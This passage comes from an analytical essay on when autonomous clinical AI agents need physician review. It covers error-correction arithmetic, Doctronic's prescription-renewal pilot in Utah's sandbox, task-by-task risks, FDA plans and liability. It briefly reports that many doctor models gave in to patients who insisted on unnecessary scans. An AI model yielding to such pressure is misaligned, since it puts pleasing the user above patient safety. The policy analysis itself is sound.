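Here e is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Suppose a physician corrects half of the errors and spoils 5% of the right decisions. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

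| AI's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Accuracy with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86.0% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 25 | 47.5 | 92.8% |
| 99% | 5 | 49.5 | 94.6% |

The physician is equally careful in every row, but her review helps only when the AI is less than about 91% accurate, because above that the AI makes too few errors for her to correct.

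The formula doesn't include the physician's own accuracy, so Emanuel and colleagues' argument goes too far. A physician who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve its results if she changes only the decisions she has good reason to think are wrong. The table also counts all errors equally. In the last row, review would still be worthwhile if each error the physician corrected was more than about ten times as harmful as each one she introduced. That is plausible if she catches fatal drug interactions and her own mistakes lead only to unnecessary blood tests.

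The evidence is thin and mixed. Physicians who edited g-AMIE's diagnoses made them worse in 13 cases and better in four. If edits were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20. But some of the physicians' other changes, such as advice to seek more urgent care, may have made patients safer.

With Doctronic's agent, a second physician would have approved about two-thirds of the renewals that the first physician held back. If the second physician was right, those objections were false alarms. Most of them would have led only to a laboratory test or a short delay for the patient. The remaining third of the held renewals may have been worth stopping.

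Reviewers can also fail by trusting the AI too much. *Beyond autonomy* cites a 2024 study in *Nature Communications* as showing that the accuracy of high-performing clinicians fell by almost 50% when they used AI, because they deferred to it even when their first judgment was right. The commentary doesn't report how many clinicians took part or what they were diagnosing, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The result is also awkward evidence for using AI as a teammate, which the commentary favours. The commentary proposes testing the clinician and the AI together, as one system, before anyone relies on them.

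*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, notes that AI alone can outperform humans who have access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but that such tasks are only part of clinical practice. Emanuel and colleagues rely on articles published since January 2024. If many of those resemble the studies of AMIE and MIRA, physicians were working in unfamiliar conditions and probably performed worse than they normally would. Sumant Ranji, a physician who replied to them in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement. Hospitals have traditionally measured both outcomes and whether staff follow processes associated with good outcomes. Emanuel and colleagues compare AI with physicians mostly on processes, such as choosing tests and following guidelines.

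None of the studies of g-AMIE, Doctronic and the Boston clinic planted errors among an agent's sound decisions, so none could measure c and s properly. Until a study measures them properly, a physician's approval is weak evidence that a decision is safe. It is also too early to remove physicians on the grounds that they do harm.

### Why the answer depends on the task

The value of review depends on what the AI is doing. It depends most on how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, whether someone would notice it in time, and what care the patient would get otherwise.

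| Task | Serious mistake | Can anyone reverse it? | Would anyone notice? | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | Missing signs of an emergency | Usually, if a clinician sees the patient soon | Only if the clinician asks more questions | A short history at the appointment |
| Renewing a prescription | Missing a side effect or a dangerous interaction | Often, by stopping the drug | The patient or pharmacist, perhaps weeks later | A quick renewal by a busy clinic, or no medicine |
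| Ordering a scan | Missing a bleed, or exposing someone to needless radiation | Not the radiation or a long delay | An unnecessary order is visible, but a missing one isn't | Waiting for a physician |
| Deciding on surgery | A needless operation, or none when the patient needs one | Often not | A surgeon may notice the first, but perhaps nobody the second | A surgeon's assessment |

History-taking is the easiest of these to leave to an AI, as long as a clinician sees the patient afterwards. In Boston, patients had their appointments within days and could mention whatever AMIE had missed. But a summary doesn't show which questions the AI failed to ask, so the clinician should still ask some of her own. The case for autonomy is much weaker when someone consults a chatbot at home and no clinician follows up.

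According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, the Utah Medical Licensing Board argued that each prescription renewal requires a fresh look at side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash, for example, a clinician works out whether the drug caused it.

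These are good reasons to ask careful questions at a renewal, but busy clinics may not always do that either. Utah's AI office took this into account in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether Doctronic's agent should need access to patients' existing health records, comparing the agent's information with what clinicians nationwide routinely have when they renew prescriptions. A patient who runs out of medicine while waiting for a physician is also at risk. For a stable patient on a low-risk drug, it seems reasonable to let an agent renew the prescription alone once it has done well under supervision, provided a physician still sees the patient regularly. A blood thinner such as warfarin is different, because the right dose changes and a mistake can cause serious bleeding. Dinc and Ardic would require a human's consent for any change to its dose.

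If a physician must approve every scan an AI agent orders, she can stop unnecessary ones. This would be useful because many of the doctor models that Peng and colleagues tested gave in to patients who insisted on an unnecessary scan. But if the agent fails to order a scan for a patient with bleeding in the brain, the physician has no order to review, so someone also has to check a sample of the patients for whom the agent did nothing. Waiting for approval could also do harm in an emergency, so it may be better to let the agent order urgent scans immediately while a physician can still cancel them. Routine scans can wait for her approval.

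Surgery has the same gap. A surgeon would normally assess the patient before operating, which gives the patient some protection from an agent that recommends surgery too readily. A patient with appendicitis has no such protection if the agent sends them home. Whether to operate also depends on which risks the patient will accept. An AI could reasonably gather information and recommend a course, but a clinician should decide with the patient, including when the decision is not to operate.

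A shortage of doctors affects how much autonomy clinical AI should have more for some tasks than for others. An AI can renew prescriptions for patients who can't get an appointment. If a rural clinic has no surgeon, an AI that decides on surgery can't fill that gap, though it could help the clinic decide whom to transfer first.

### What the rules allow now

A 2024 law lets Utah's AI office temporarily waive state rules for a company that agrees to monitoring. The office's agreement with Doctronic lasts 12 months (*Doctronic Final Agreement*, 2026). In a letter on 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made, and called for the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter.

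The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused the next day, because a physician was still approving every renewal. In its letter, the department said that in phase two a clinician reviews prescriptions soon after the agent issues them, which sounds stricter than the 10% check that Fierce Healthcare reported. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review at any stage. HealthDay reported that the state later dropped two drugs from the list.

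About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard from users who liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages. It had no robust evidence of benefit to patients, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Measuring benefit later makes sense for safety, but it means the state can't yet say whether the agent reaches people who would otherwise go without medicine, and reaching them is the main argument for giving it autonomy.

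The American College of Physicians objects to any later phase in which the agent approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It argues that high agreement between the agent and physicians doesn't by itself show that the agent is safe to use alone.

Agreement with physicians is nevertheless a main condition in Utah's newer pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three announced in October: Nolla's agent for acne prescriptions, August AI's agent for prescription renewals, and Expect Fitness's program for planning pelvic floor exercises. Before physicians can review less of its work, Nolla's agent must agree with them in at least 95% of cases and miss none of the hard stops for patients who shouldn't get the drug. Doctronic's agent would fail the 95% test on the first physician's verdict (91%) but pass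 if either physician's approval counts (97%), so how a company counts agreement can determine whether its agent advances.

The rule about hard stops focuses better on serious harm, but it needs many more patients than the first phase may provide. Suppose ten of Nolla's first 100 patients have a reason not to get the drug. An agent that misses a quarter of such patients would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. Simulated patients could help because researchers can write several hundred cases with a hard stop without waiting for real patients.

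Utah can waive only its own rules, so the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, could still decide that a prescribing agent needs its approval. In January, the FDA declined to comment on Doctronic and said the matter lay outside its authority, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review). By July, it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026).

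The FDA is now considering a broader approach. In August, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October. One idea is to assess a device's competence somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess physicians, first with benchmarks and then in clinical use. Another is to judge risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a scale of independence from calculating a risk score to prescribing a drug. Devices for patients may need tighter controls than devices for clinicians, because patients are less likely to recognize a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

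The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. For an autonomous agent, that would work only if someone looked for errors in cases that no clinician had reviewed. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it creates no new rules for now.

ChestLink has a CE mark, which allows its maker to sell it in Europe as meeting European requirements. *Beyond autonomy* reports that it has a sensitivity of 99.9% and handles 36.4% of normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. If those figures held for 1,000 normal and 1,000 abnormal X-rays, ChestLink would correctly clear 364, wrongly clear about one, and leave the other 1,635 to radiologists. This autonomy is much narrower than a doctor agent would need, because ChestLink doesn't have to question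 anyone and can leave every difficult image to a human.

### Who is liable when no clinician approved the decision?

In the United States, this is unsettled. James Hennessy, a lawyer who works with healthcare companies, says in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) that there isn't yet enough case law to show how courts would rule. Physicians who use AI still answer to their state licensing boards. But a board can discipline a physician without deciding who should compensate the patient, and it isn't clear what a physician has done wrong if she never saw the case.

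Utah's waivers don't settle who is liable either. Holland & Knight explain that the agreements for the three newer pilots protect companies and their clinicians from certain kinds of enforcement by the state, but not from liability, and leave the professional standard of care unchanged. An injured patient might therefore sue the company, the supervising clinician or both. Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name even when no person wrote them, which could draw that clinician into a lawsuit over a decision the software made.

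Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its agent to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Insurance makes it more likely that money will be available for compensation, but it doesn't establish who owes it. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract between Utah and Doctronic unclear about the company's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone. Utah lists liability among the subjects people have asked it to examine.

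People who disagree about autonomy also disagree about responsibility. Dinc and Ardic leave it with clinicians, while Bergman would give a real share to the clinic or hospital that uses the AI. It would be unfair to put all of it on a physician who checks 10% of prescriptions once a month, because she cannot prevent harm from the other 90%. The company decides when its agent escalates, and a more permissive setting lets the company complete more renewals without paying a physician. If it had to pay for the harm from missed escalations, it would have a good reason to keep the setting cautious.
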